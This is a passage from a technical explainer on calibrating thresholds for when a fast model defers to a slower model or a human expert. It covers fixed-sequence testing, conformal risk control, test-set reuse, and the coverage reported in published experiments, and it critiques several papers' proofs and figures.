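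The sequential version begins at a predicted survival probability of 90%, where the event rate should be close to the limit if the model's predictions are accurate. A second search begins at 95% in case 90% is already too permissive. Each search uses half of α and moves towards more permissive thresholds until its first failure, and the rule adopts the more permissive of the two results. Starting at 90% and 95% also avoids testing very strict thresholds that select only a handful of patients.

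The sequential method can be the more cautious of the two valid methods when the estimates are noisy, because one unlucky bound can end the search early. Sesia and Svetnik saw this happen in their experiments. A very fine grid can make this worse when the bounds fluctuate, even though testing more thresholds in a fixed sequence doesn't require a smaller α for each test. With a uniform bound, a later threshold can still pass after an earlier one fails.

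### A middle model between the fast model and the staff

The shop could add a slower, more accurate model and use two thresholds. The fast model answers when U(x) < u₁, the slower model when u₁ ≤ U(x) < u₂, and the staff when U(x) ≥ u₂. Zeng and colleagues study this rule in *HyPAC* and state that the overall risk never falls as either threshold increases.

The statement holds for u₂, because raising it moves cases from the staff, whose loss is zero by convention, to the middle model. For u₁ it depends on an extra assumption. The proof reasons that a model which is more accurate overall must be at least as accurate within every range of scores, and that doesn't follow. *PAC Reasoning*, which shares several authors with *HyPAC*, gives the exact difference in its appendix. If d₁ and d₂ are the losses of the fast and middle models on a case, raising u₁ from a to b changes the overall risk by

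E[ (d₁ − d₂) · 1{a ≤ U(x) < b} ],

which is negative if the fast model does better in that range. Suppose the shop's middle model makes nine errors on the 440 complaints that score below 0.5, compared with 16 for the fast model, and they are distributed as follows.

| Score range | Complaints | Errors of the fast model | Errors of the middle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 150 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 110 | 2 | 4 |
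| 0.2 to 0.3 | 80 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 40 | 7 | 2 |

With u₂ fixed at 0.5, raising u₁ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 gives 9, 8, 6, 8, 11 and 16 errors, so the observed risk falls and then rises.

A second problem would remain even if the risk rose with both thresholds. The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues computes a bound for every pair of thresholds and chooses the cheapest pair that passes, without dividing α. Their proof uses fixed-sequence testing, but it orders the pairs from largest to smallest, so the unsafe pairs come first. They then assume that an error can occur only at the first unsafe pair, although any later unsafe pair could also pass by luck. This would do no harm with a single threshold and a bound that only rises with it, because a larger unsafe threshold could pass only if the smallest unsafe one did too. With pairs, however, there can be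 several smallest unsafe ones, and each adds its own chance of failure. For example, neither (0.1, 0.5) nor (0.3, 0.4) is larger than the other in both thresholds, so each could be unsafe while every pair smaller than it was safe.

*PAC Reasoning* avoids both difficulties by testing a list of complete policies in an order fixed beforehand. The stopping rule and the proof through the first unsafe candidate still hold, whether risk rises or falls along the list. The shop might write the following list before looking at its labels.

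| Policy (u₁, u₂) | Complaints settled without staff | Errors | Exact bound on overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 260 | 4 | 1.8% |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 340 | 3 | 1.5% |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 400 | 4 | 1.8% |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 440 | 6 | 2.4% |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 440 | 8 | 2.9% |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 440 | 11 | 3.6% |

The last policy fails, so the shop adopts (0.3, 0.5). The fast model settles 340 complaints, the middle model 100 and the staff 60. The two models handle 88% of complaints, up from 68% with the fast model alone.

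The result depends on a good list. If the shop had started with (0, 0.5), where the middle model answers everything below 0.5, the nine errors would have given a bound of 3.1% and the staff would have had to decide every complaint. A shop that didn't know a good order could divide α over all 20 pairs in its grid, leaving 0.25% for each. It could then test the pairs in any order, but a pair would pass only with four errors or fewer. The best choice would be (0.2, 0.4), which settles 80% of complaints without the staff.

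Candès and colleagues handle several fast models with a single threshold. They train a router, a small model that picks one of the fast models for each case, and treat the chosen model's answer and uncertainty score as the output of one fast model. As with one fast model, raising the threshold can never lower the overall risk. Training the router takes a separate set of labelled cases, and for future cases the shop would have to finalize the router before calibration.

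A router that maximizes accuracy can send cases to the expert unnecessarily. Candès and colleagues give the example of a model that is always right but whose uncertainty scores are always high. The router would choose this model every time, and the threshold would then send its correct answers to the expert. The researchers therefore train the router to reduce the expected number of cases the expert has to label, using smooth approximations of the threshold rule so that they can apply gradient methods.

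## What can be promised, and what a held-out test set shows

Fixed-sequence testing gave the shop a threshold of 0.3 and a guarantee about the true risk of the resulting rule. The shop can never observe that risk. It can only count wrong decisions, for example in a backlog or on a test set, and the guarantee for a count is different. The table lists four statements that a calibration method can support, where û is the selected threshold, N is the number of test cases, and t is a margin above the tolerance.

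| Statement | What is random | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The true risk R(û) is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − α | The calibration sample | The population of cases |
| The average loss on a given pool of cases is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − α | The selection of cases that the expert labels for calibration | The pool and all its labels, known or not |
| The expected loss on the next case is at most ε | The calibration sample and the next case | The population of cases |
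| The average loss on N test cases is at most ε + t, with probability at least 1 − α − exp(−2Nt²) | The calibration sample and the test sample | The population of cases |

All four statements are about averages, so none covers an individual case. The shop's fast model could be wrong on one in eight complaints with photographed receipts and still meet a 3% limit overall. To get closer to individual cases, *ReCIRC* (2026) estimates how each input's risk changes with the threshold. Its guarantee for the average holds even if those estimates are poor, but its control of each input's risk is approximate and depends on accurate estimates.

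### A fixed pool of cases

Suppose the shop has a backlog of 10,000 undecided complaints and wants at most 300 errors in it. Candès and colleagues solve this problem. The staff decide a random selection of the complaints, the shop computes its bounds from those, and with 95% probability the finished backlog contains no more than 300 errors. The staff's decisions on the selected complaints can also replace the fast model's answers, which can only reduce the number of errors.

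*PAC Reasoning* includes a version of its method for this setting. Its resampling bound is wide enough here because only the cases in the backlog matter, and the guarantee does not cover cases outside it.

A guarantee on the true risk covers future complaints, but it doesn't cap the number of errors in any one batch. If the true risk is exactly 3%, the next 10,000 complaints will contain more than 300 errors about 48% of the time.

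### The loss on a test set

The test-set statement in the table comes from *PAC Reasoning*. It assumes that the test cases are independent of the calibration data and that losses lie between 0 and 1. Write R̂(û) for the average loss on the N test cases. The proof has four steps:

1. If R̂(û) exceeds ε + t, then either the true risk R(û) exceeds ε, or R̂(û) exceeds R(û) by more than t.
2. The true risk exceeds ε with probability at most α, by the guarantee for the selected threshold.
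3. Once calibration has fixed û, the test losses are independent draws with mean R(û). By Hoeffding's inequality, their average exceeds R(û) by more than t with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). This holds for every possible û, so it also holds overall.
4. The chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P( R̂(û) ≤ ε + t ) ≥ 1 − α − exp(−2Nt²).

Suppose the shop tests its rule on 1,000 new complaints and accepts a total failure chance of 10%. Calibration uses 5%, which leaves 5% for the test. Setting exp(−2000t²) equal to 0.05 gives t = 3.9 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees only that the observed error rate will be at most 6.9%.

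For zero-one loss, the exact binomial distribution gives a much smaller margin. If the true risk is at most 3%, a high test error count is most likely when the risk is exactly 3%. In that case, the chance of more than 39 errors in 1,000 test cases is 4.4%, and the chance of more than 38 is 6.2%. The shop can therefore set t to 0.9 percentage points and expect a test error rate of at most 3.9%, with the same total failure chance.

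The margin t can't be zero. A rule with a true risk of exactly 3% satisfies the guarantee, but it makes more than 30 errors on about 45% of test sets of 1,000 cases. A larger test set doesn't help, since this share approaches one half as N grows. If the true risk is 2%, the rule makes more than 30 errors on about 1% of such test sets. The chance of passing a test with no margin depends on how far the true risk is below ε, which the guarantee doesn't determine.

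### A fresh test set and a reused one

The shop can also compute an upper confidence bound from a fresh test set. The threshold is already fixed when the shop looks at the test labels, so the single-threshold bound applies without a correction for searching over thresholds. If the rule with threshold 0.3 makes 12 errors on 1,000 new complaints, the exact 95% upper bound on its true risk is 1.9%. This bound is valid even if calibration went wrong, provided that the test complaints are a fair sample of later ones.

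With a 3% limit, the shop could read the result as follows.

| Errors in 1,000 fresh complaints | What the test alone shows |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | The 95% upper bound is below 3% |
| 21 to 39 | The true risk could be on either side of 3% |
| 40 or more | A true risk of 3% or less would produce so many errors less than 5% of the time |

The bound no longer holds if the shop changes the rule in response to the result and retests it on the same complaints. Suppose the shop tests 20 revised rules this way, each with a true risk just above 3%. Each has a 3.3% chance of passing by making 20 or fewer errors. If their results were independent, at least one would pass about half the time, and the shop would adopt an unsafe rule while claiming 95% confidence that it was safe.

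Choosing each revision in light of earlier test results can make the problem worse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that, with k models and n test cases, the estimates have an error on the order of √(ln k / n) if the models are chosen independently of the test data, but that a simple adaptive strategy can bias them by up to the order of √(k/n). For 20 models and 1,000 cases, these are about 5.5 and 14 percentage points, ignoring constants. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the bound guarantees nothing once k reaches n.

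Popular benchmarks have held up better than this worst case, despite years of reuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* attributes this partly to models tending to make the same mistakes, so that testing another one adds less chance that some model passes by luck. Neighbouring thresholds on one score should behave the same way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a method for reusing a test set with a guarantee, by limiting how much each answer reveals about the test data. For a team that revises its rule once or twice a year, collecting new labels is simpler.

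If the shop lowers its threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 after a poor test result, the calibration guarantee for the overall limit still holds, because lowering the threshold can only reduce the overall risk or leave it unchanged. The guarantee does not cover raising the threshold after a good result.

### How to read 89 and 85 successes in 100 runs

*PAC Reasoning* reports how often its method kept the test loss within the tolerance at α = 5%, which sets a target success rate of 95%. The method succeeded in 89 of 100 runs on the mathematics problems, with a tolerance of 3%, and in 85 of 100 on the logic puzzles, with a tolerance of 8%. The exact 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are 81.2% to 94.4% and 76.5% to 91.4%, both below the target.

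The guarantee concerns the true risk, and a safe rule can fail on a test set by chance, so these counts don't refute it. The mathematics experiment had 11 failures. Its runs used 200 test problems and had an average test loss of 2.06%. If the true risk had been exactly 2.06% in every run, about 12% of fresh test sets of that size would still have shown a loss above 3%.

On the puzzles, with 500 test cases and an average loss of 6.18%, the same calculation gives a failure rate of only about 4%, but the observed rate was 15%. The test loss also varied more between runs than test sampling alone would explain, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points instead of 1.1. The selected thresholds must therefore have differed in risk, and in some runs the true risk was probably above 8%.

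*PAC Reasoning* computed its bounds in a way that could have contributed to this. By the earlier estimate, its resampling bound falls below the true risk about 12% of the time, not 5%. We can't tell from the experiments how many of the failures this caused, because the true risk of each selected rule is unknown.

Each run also divides the same benchmark into calibration and test cases, so the two sets aren't independent. Suppose that at some threshold the fast model has 17 losses among the 500 mathematics problems. If only five of them are among the 300 calibration problems, the normal bound is about 2.9% and the threshold passes. The other 12 are then among the 200 test problems, where the loss is 6%. With an independent test set, an unusually low loss in the calibration sample wouldn't raise the loss in the test sample. *PAC Reasoning* states that its intervals describe success on the fixed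 benchmark data, not coverage of the population risk.

A better check of the theorem would allow a margin for test noise. With the exact binomial tail and a total failure probability of 10%, this margin is two percentage points in both experiments. If the bounds are valid and the test sets are independent, at least 90% of runs should therefore show a loss of at most 5% on the mathematics problems and 10% on the puzzles.

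Adding a confidence bound greatly increased the number of successful runs. When the observed error was compared directly with the tolerance, only 36 and 0 runs succeeded. With a second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 and tested at a 10% tolerance, 87 to 92 runs succeeded, depending on the dataset and the uncertainty score.

However, one of the baseline results looks wrong. For a fixed threshold of 0.05 on the mathematics problems, *PAC Reasoning* reports an average test loss of 1.79% with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, but also reports that only 15 of 100 runs kept the loss within 3%. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 24% of runs could exceed 3% with that average and standard deviation, so the figures can't describe the same runs.

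### Conformal risk control

The third statement in the table limits the expected loss on the next case and has no failure probability α. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) achieves this with a simple formula. For deferral with losses between 0 and 1, the user selects the largest threshold u that satisfies

( n · R̂(u) + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ ε,

where R̂(u) is now the average loss on the n calibration cases. The formula adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss. At a threshold of 0.4, the shop's nine errors give 10/501 = 2.0%, and at 0.5 its 16 errors give 17/501 = 3.4%. The method therefore selects 0.4, and the fast model keeps 80% of complaints instead of 68%.

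The proof requires only that the calibration cases and the next case are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution always meet this condition. The argument compares û with a threshold that nobody can compute:

1. Add the next case to the calibration set, and let u\* be the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most ε.
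2. The next case has a loss of at most 1, so any threshold that passes the formula also keeps that average within ε. Therefore û is at most u\*.
3. A case's loss can only rise or stay level as the threshold goes up, so the next case's loss at û is at most its loss at u\*.
4. The choice of u\* treats all n + 1 cases alike. The next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at u\* equals the expected average over all of them, which is at most ε.

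Step 3 requires the expert's answers to have zero loss. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general system that switches from an existing policy to a fallback. If the fallback never violates the loss limit, the paper's algorithm keeps the expected risk at or below the tolerance. If the fallback can violate the limit, the expected risk may exceed the tolerance, but under further conditions the excess is of order log n / n.

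The shop has used this selection rule before. With 500 complaints and a 3% limit, the formula allows up to 14 errors. Taking the largest threshold whose observed error is under 3% allows the same number, so that procedure also comes with a guarantee, but only on average.

This allows a check on the "Naive control" baseline, which never met the tolerance on the logic puzzles. For random splits with 500 calibration puzzles and an 8% tolerance, the proof shows that the baseline's expected test loss is at most 41/501, or 8.2%. *PAC Reasoning* reports an average of 9.6% over 100 runs, with a standard error of 0.1 points. Chance can't explain this difference, so the calibration and test losses in that experiment were probably not comparable in some way.

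### What a guarantee on average gives up

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expectation is over both the calibration data and the test point. Calibration samples that lead to a risk of 2% can therefore offset others that lead to 4%. Small excesses over the limit are common, but large ones are not. A threshold with a true risk of 4.5% would pass in only about 4% of samples of 500.

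The average is a reasonable target for a company that calibrates a separate rule for each of 200 shops, because lucky and unlucky calibrations roughly cancel out. It is less suitable for one shop that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for years, because an unlucky calibration sample would expose every later complaint to the same excess risk.

A high-probability guarantee doesn't ensure that the average risk is at most ε either. In the 5% of samples where the guarantee fails, the risk could in principle be as high as 100%, which would allow an average of 7.9%. The difference is small for the shop. Its fast model is wrong on only 5.6% of complaints even if it keeps them all, so the average can't exceed about 3.1%.

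### Limits on average for accepted cases

The proof of conformal risk control fails for accepted-case risk because it requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos replaces that requirement with a measure of stability, which is how much a case's loss rises when the threshold is selected from the other n cases instead of all n + 1. If this rise, averaged over the n + 1 cases, is at most β, the expected loss on a new case is at most ε + β. For a loss that moves in one direction, conformal risk control has β = 0.

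To limit accepted-case risk, Angelopoulos uses a loss of 1 for a kept error, 0 for a kept correct answer and ε for a deferred case. The extra term β is then at most

2 · max(ε, 1 − ε) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one case is removed. A good score usually makes K small, because the error rate crosses the limit only once and quickly.

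Angelopoulos adds this term directly to the limit on accepted-case risk. But an expected loss of at most ε + β implies only

accepted-case risk ≤ ε + β / coverage,

so the term needs to be divided by coverage. At 60% coverage, a β of 0.006 adds one percentage point, and at 5% coverage it adds 12. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* similarly notes that the stability method certifies an expected loss over all cases and doesn't handle the ratio directly.

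In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on accepted errors, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, accuracy among accepted images was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it with one. A high-probability method with a 10% chance of failure accepted fewer images, and its results varied more. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data and leaves a guarantee for that estimate to future work.

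*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds the excess without estimating stability. It uses the largest gap between true and observed risk at any of m candidate thresholds, which is of order √(ln m / n). This requires no assumption about the score, but for the shop's m = 5 thresholds and n = 500 complaints, a standard version of the bound, √(ln m / (2n)), is 4.0 percentage points, which is more than the whole 3% tolerance.

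Wang and colleagues propose a simpler rule in *LEC*. They select the largest threshold at which

errors among kept cases + 1 ≤ ε × number of kept cases.

For the shop, a threshold of 0.4 gives 9 + 1 = 10 on the left side of the inequality and 3% of 400, or 12, on the right, so it passes. A threshold of 0.5 gives 17 on the left and 13.2 on the right, so it fails. Under the accepted-case limit, the method therefore keeps 80% of complaints, compared with 52% for fixed-sequence testing with the exact bound.

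In experiments with 500 random splits per dataset, the average error among accepted answers stayed within the limit. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, *LEC* with a 5% error limit accepted 71.9% of the correct answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, while a rule based on exact binomial bounds accepted 62.4%.

However, the proof of the guarantee has a gap. It treats the selected threshold as if it depended equally on all n + 1 cases, although the method computes it from only n of them. Conformal risk control can account for that difference because, in its setting, lowering the threshold never increases the loss, but that condition doesn't hold here.

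The guarantee can fail. Suppose the uncertainty score is pure noise, the fast model is wrong on 12% of cases, and the limit is 10%. Every accepted answer then has a 12% chance of being wrong, so the only way to meet the limit is to accept nothing. But *LEC* accepts some cases whenever the ten lowest-scoring calibration cases contain no errors, since 0 + 1 ≤ 10% × 10. This happens in about 28% of calibration sets, and the rule accepts cases in some other sets too. Whenever it accepts an answer, the chance of an error is 12%, even averaged over all calibration sets. The violation is small in this example, and the experiments suggest that it is rarely visible with a useful score. Anyone who needs a proven limit on accepted-case risk can use fixed-sequence testing with the exact bound, but coverage will be lower.

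## How many cases the fast model keeps in experiments

With overall risk limited to 3%, the shop's fast model keeps 68% of complaints. In published experiments, coverage runs from zero to almost 100%, depending on how often the fast model errs, how well its score ranks the cases, how strict the limit is, and how many calibration cases there are. Most of the experiments below come from work introduced in earlier sections. A newer paper, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026), lets a simulated robot arm ask for help at each step of a task.

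| Study and task | Who answers deferred cases | Risk and tolerance | Calibration cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv, CIFAR-10 photographs | Nobody | Accepted-case, 1% | About 5,000 | 78.6% |
| Candès and colleagues, ImageNet photographs | Recorded expert labels | Overall, 5% | Random draws from the dataset | 59.6% |
| Candès and colleagues, political leaning of news | Recorded expert labels | Overall, 5% | Random draws from the dataset | 13.8% |
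| *PAC Reasoning*, mathematics | A reasoning model | Overall, 3% | 300 | 78.5% |
| *PAC Reasoning*, logic puzzles | A reasoning model | Overall, 8% | 500 | 77.5% |
| Jung and colleagues, comparing summaries | Nobody | Accepted-case, 10% | 500 | 55.7% |
| Jung and colleagues, comparing chatbot answers | Nobody | Accepted-case, 15% | 500 | 63.2% |
| Shen, best model on science questions | Nobody | Accepted-case, 20% | 200 | 99.8% |
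| Shen, best model on misconceptions | Nobody | Accepted-case, 20% | 200 | 43.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, robot tasks | A trained policy | Task failure, 20% (60% on long tasks) | 200 | 51.0% of steps |

The failure probability α is 0.1% for Geifman and El-Yaniv, 10% for Jung and colleagues, and 5% for the others. The methods can't be ranked from these rows, because the tasks, limits and fast models all differ. Most of the language models are small or a few years old, so current models would probably keep more of the same cases. None of these experiments had a person answering the deferred cases as they arrived.

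### Photographs

The CIFAR-10 result from 2017 is the oldest in the table. Without a reject option, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network got 6.5% of the images wrong. Under the 1% limit, it kept 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Looser limits of 3% and 5% raised coverage to 89.7% and 96.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network kept only 21.3% of the images under a 2% limit and 59.5% under a 10% limit. A better network kept more images. On ImageNet, with a 5% limit on errors in the top guess, ResNet-50 kept 48.8% and the older VGG-16 kept 42.8%.

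However, the risk bounds in the paper look too low. At the 1% limit, the calibration figures correspond to about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images. Dividing α = 0.1% among the algorithm's 13 tests gives an exact binomial bound of about 1.5% for that count. Even a single test at the full 0.1% would give 1.3%, but the paper reports 0.99%, which matches an α of about 12%. The other five CIFAR-10 results have the same problem. The 78.6% still fairly describes how many images this network can keep at an error rate near 1%, but guaranteeing the limit with 99.9% confidence would have required lower coverage.

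### Expert labels saved on text, images and proteins

Candès and colleagues report the share of a dataset that needs no expert label, after subtracting the labels used for calibration. GPT-4o labeled the three text datasets, with its stated confidence as the score, and an image classifier labeled ImageNet. The tolerance was 5% throughout. The last column below, which is not from the paper, divides 5% by the error rate of the AI labels. This gives the share that could keep AI labels if cases were chosen at random, the error rate were known and calibration needed no expert labels.

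| Dataset | Error of AI labels alone | Expert labels saved | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 20.2% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 23.1% |

On ImageNet, ordering cases by the classifier's score more than doubled the saving relative to a random order. GPT-4o's stated confidence was much less useful. GPT-4o's labels were more accurate on misinformation than on global warming, yet the saving on misinformation was smaller and fell below the random-order figure. Calibration accounts for part of that shortfall, but a good score would have more than offset its effect.

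A fixed threshold sometimes did better. Deferring every article with a score of 0.1 or more saved 17.8% of the labels for political leaning, with an error of 2.95%. The same threshold saved 62.5% of the labels on global warming, but with an error of 10.1%, twice the tolerance. Without expert labels, a user can't tell whether a fixed threshold keeps the error within the tolerance.

The method also works for numerical labels. When GPT-4o rated the sentiment of phrases between 0 and 1, tolerances of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015 on the squared error saved 16.0%, 33.3% and 50.9% of the expert ratings. For protein structures, the fast model was AlphaFold and the loss was the mean squared deviation from the structure found by experiment. A tolerance of 0.36, which is about how much two experimental structures of the same protein differ, saved 19.9% of the experiments, and a tolerance of 1.0 saved 34.0%.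 The bounds for both tasks used the normal approximation, and the error exceeded the 0.36 tolerance in slightly more than the allowed 5% of runs.

The largest gain on text came from adding a second model, with a router that chose between the two for each article, and training a new uncertainty score together with the router. This saved 41.6% of the labels for political leaning, compared with 13.8% for GPT-4o alone and 8.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

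### Reasoning models

*PAC Reasoning* compares its method with empirical calibration and a learned router. Empirical calibration, which the paper calls "Naive control", uses no confidence bound. The router is a small classifier that reads the question and predicts whether it needs the reasoning model. It was trained on 2,000 examples from eight other benchmarks and does not use the tolerance. The paper's method and empirical calibration both use token probabilities as the score here. The figures after ± are standard deviations across 100 random splits.

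| Method | Expert calls, mathematics | Loss (limit 3%) | Expert calls, puzzles | Loss (limit 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a confidence bound | 21.5% ± 17.9 | 2.1% | 22.5% ± 7.5 | 6.2% |
| Empirical calibration | 6.0% ± 2.8 | 3.5% | 5.5% ± 1.6 | 9.6% |
| Learned router | 2.0% ± 0.7 | 4.4% | 23.8% ± 1.4 | 7.8% |

The bound was the only method with an average loss clearly under both limits, but a user could not have predicted what share of the mathematics problems it would send to the reasoning model. It might send 4% with one split and 39% with another. The 3% limit corresponds to only about nine losses in 300 calibration problems, so one or two more can stop the search much earlier. The limit for the puzzles corresponds to 40 losses in 500, and the share sent varied less than half as much.

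Coverage also depends on the pair of models. With a pair based on Llama 3.1, the fast model kept only 31% of the mathematics problems and 50% of the puzzles, even at a looser tolerance of 10%.

*PAC Reasoning* also adjusted the tolerances so that the bound and empirical calibration called the expert about equally often. Two of the eight comparisons are below.

| Task | Method | Tolerance | Expert calls | Accuracy |
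|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | With a confidence bound | 2.0% | 38.5% ± 21.9 | 95.1% |
| Mathematics | Empirical calibration | 1.0% | 40.9% ± 17.0 | 95.1% |
| Puzzles | With a confidence bound | 9.0% | 15.0% ± 6.4 | 84.2% |
| Puzzles | Empirical calibration | 6.8% | 14.8% ± 3.3 | 84.2% |

The accuracies match because both methods rank the cases by the same score, so at the same call rate they keep nearly the same cases. The bound gives assurance that the loss will stay within the tolerance, but it doesn't improve the ranking. In all eight comparisons, the average loss was below the tolerance with the bound and slightly above it with empirical calibration. A user could get the same results from empirical calibration by setting the tolerance to 6.8% when the real limit is 9%, but would need something like a bound to know how much to subtract.

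These runs give more reason to doubt empirical calibration's 9.6% loss on the puzzles in the main comparison. With a tolerance of 8.2%, it called the expert on 9.7% of cases and had a loss of 8.4%, in line with conformal risk control. The main comparison's slightly stricter tolerance of 8% should have led to more expert calls and a lower loss, but there were fewer calls and the loss was higher. The main comparison therefore probably makes empirical calibration look worse than it is.

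### Eleven small language models

Shen ran all eleven models on a laptop and used their stated confidence as the score. Each of the 22 combinations of model and test used 200 questions for calibration. The test sets had 1,271 science questions and 617 questions on misconceptions. The table gives the accuracy on all test questions and the coverage under a 20% limit on accepted-case risk. "None" means no threshold passed, so a person would answer every question.

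| Model | Science, accuracy | Science, coverage | Misconceptions, accuracy | Misconceptions, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 33.7% | None | 22.4% | None |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 66.5% | None | 42.9% | None |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 75.0% | None | 59.0% | None |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 87.9% | 93.3% | 69.2% | None |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 91.8% | 99.8% | 78.5% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 26.4% | None | 24.8% | None |
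| Llama 3.2, 3B | 63.5% | None | 41.6% | None |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 75.8% | None | 50.7% | None |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 25.5% | None | 23.7% | None |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 72.6% | None | 41.2% | None |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 89.2% | None | 67.1% | None |

Deferral did little in two of the three combinations that passed. Both Qwen models already had error rates well under 20% on the science questions, so the calibrated thresholds let them answer nearly all of them. The threshold turned an unacceptable error rate into an acceptable one only for the largest model on the misconception questions. That model got 21.5% of all the questions wrong, but 14.2% of the 43.6% it kept.

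The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed on the science questions, although it was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which passed. An unlucky calibration sample could explain this. Shen divides α among all the distinct confidence levels, which numbered about 20 on average. With 20 levels, a model that keeps all 200 questions passes only if it makes at most 24 errors, and a model with Gemma's error rate of 10.8% would exceed that in about a quarter of samples.

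At a 10% limit, no combination passed. To pass with the same 20 levels, a model that keeps every question could make at most eight errors in 200, an observed rate of 4%. The best model's true error rate on the science questions was about 8%, so it would typically make 16 errors. It would need about 2,200 calibration questions to have an even chance of passing, or about 750 if Shen had tested a single threshold fixed in advance. The failures at 10% therefore reflect the small calibration set as well as the models' weakness.

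### Agreement with human judges

Jung and colleagues limit how often a language model that compares two texts may disagree with the majority of human annotators. Their system starts with a cheap judge, Mistral-7B, and hands uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. Each judge has its own uncertainty threshold, and if GPT-4 also exceeds its threshold, the system gives no verdict.

The system shows the judge a few preferences from one human annotator, asks for its verdict, and repeats this with examples from other annotators. The score is based on how much the verdicts agree.

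GPT-4 without a reject option agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 63.2% of them and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits, close to the guaranteed 90%. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. On summaries, with a target of 90%, coverage was 55.7%. Setting GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate covered 57.7% of the summaries but met the target in fewer than half of the splits, so here the guarantee reduced coverage by only 2 percentage points.

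The comparisons the system didn't judge were also harder for people. With a 90% target on the chatbot data, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority on those comparisons, compared with 90.2% on the ones the system judged.

### A robot that asks for help

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small added network predicts how far the model's next action is from what an expert would do. If the prediction exceeds the threshold, a separately trained policy acts as the expert and chooses the action instead. The loss is 1 if the whole task fails, regardless of which of the two chose the actions. Unlike in the shop, deferring every step does not guarantee zero risk, because the expert policy can also fail.

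With the model π₀-FAST, the robot deferred to the expert at 49.0% of steps on average, and its success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Deferring equally often but at random steps gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to defer. Across three models and four groups of tasks, the success rate reached the target in 11 of 12 settings. In the remaining setting it was 78.9% against a target of 80%, a gap within the noise of the evaluation.

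These success rates are hard to reconcile with the calibration rule, though. With 200 calibration episodes, ten candidate thresholds and a 20% limit on failures, a threshold passes only if the robot fails at most 25 times, a success rate of at least 87.5%. A threshold with a true success rate of 78.9% would pass about 0.1% of the time, and one with a rate of 83.2%, the best π₀-FAST reached in the evaluation, would pass about 6% of the time. The calibration episodes may have been easier than the evaluation episodes, in which case the guarantee does not apply to the evaluation.

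More calibration data let the robot work alone more often. As the number of calibration episodes rose from 50 to 400, the share of steps with a request for help fell from 55.1% to 45.9%, and the success rate stayed near 72%.

### When deferral pays for itself

Coverage overstates the saving, because the fast model usually has to answer a case before the rule can score it. When the case then goes to the expert, that work is wasted. Let C_f be the cost of running the fast model on one case, C_e the cost of an expert answer, and c the coverage. The rule costs C_f + (1 − c) · C_e per case, compared with C_e for the expert alone, so the saving per case is

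s = c · C_e − C_f.

Assuming that deferred cases take the expert no more work than others, the saving is positive only if coverage exceeds C_f / C_e. On the logic puzzles in *PAC Reasoning*, the fast model used about 54% as many tokens as the reasoning model, so keeping 77.5% of the puzzles saved only 23% of the tokens. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, the fast model kept 23% of the puzzles, and the total was 35% more tokens than the reasoning model used alone. The learned router called the expert about as often as the calibrated rule but saved 40% of the tokens, presumably because it decides from the question and can skip the fast model on deferred puzzles.

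The saving in money was larger, because a token from the fast model costs a third as much. The bill for 500 puzzles fell 57%, from $4.64 to $1.98, while running time fell only 27%.

Calibration adds a one-time cost C_cal, which covers running the fast model on the calibration cases, getting the expert's answers and measuring the losses. The rule becomes cheaper than the expert alone after

N* = C_cal / s

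cases. If s is zero or negative, it never does. For the puzzles, s is about half a cent. Running the fast model on 500 calibration puzzles costs about $0.72, and expert answers for the roughly 316 different puzzles that the resampling procedure selects cost about $2.93. The break-even point is therefore about 690 puzzles, if checking the answers is free. The experiment's test set had only 500. With calibration included, *PAC Reasoning* reports an average of 7,530 tokens per puzzle, slightly more than the 7,340 that the reasoning model used on its own.

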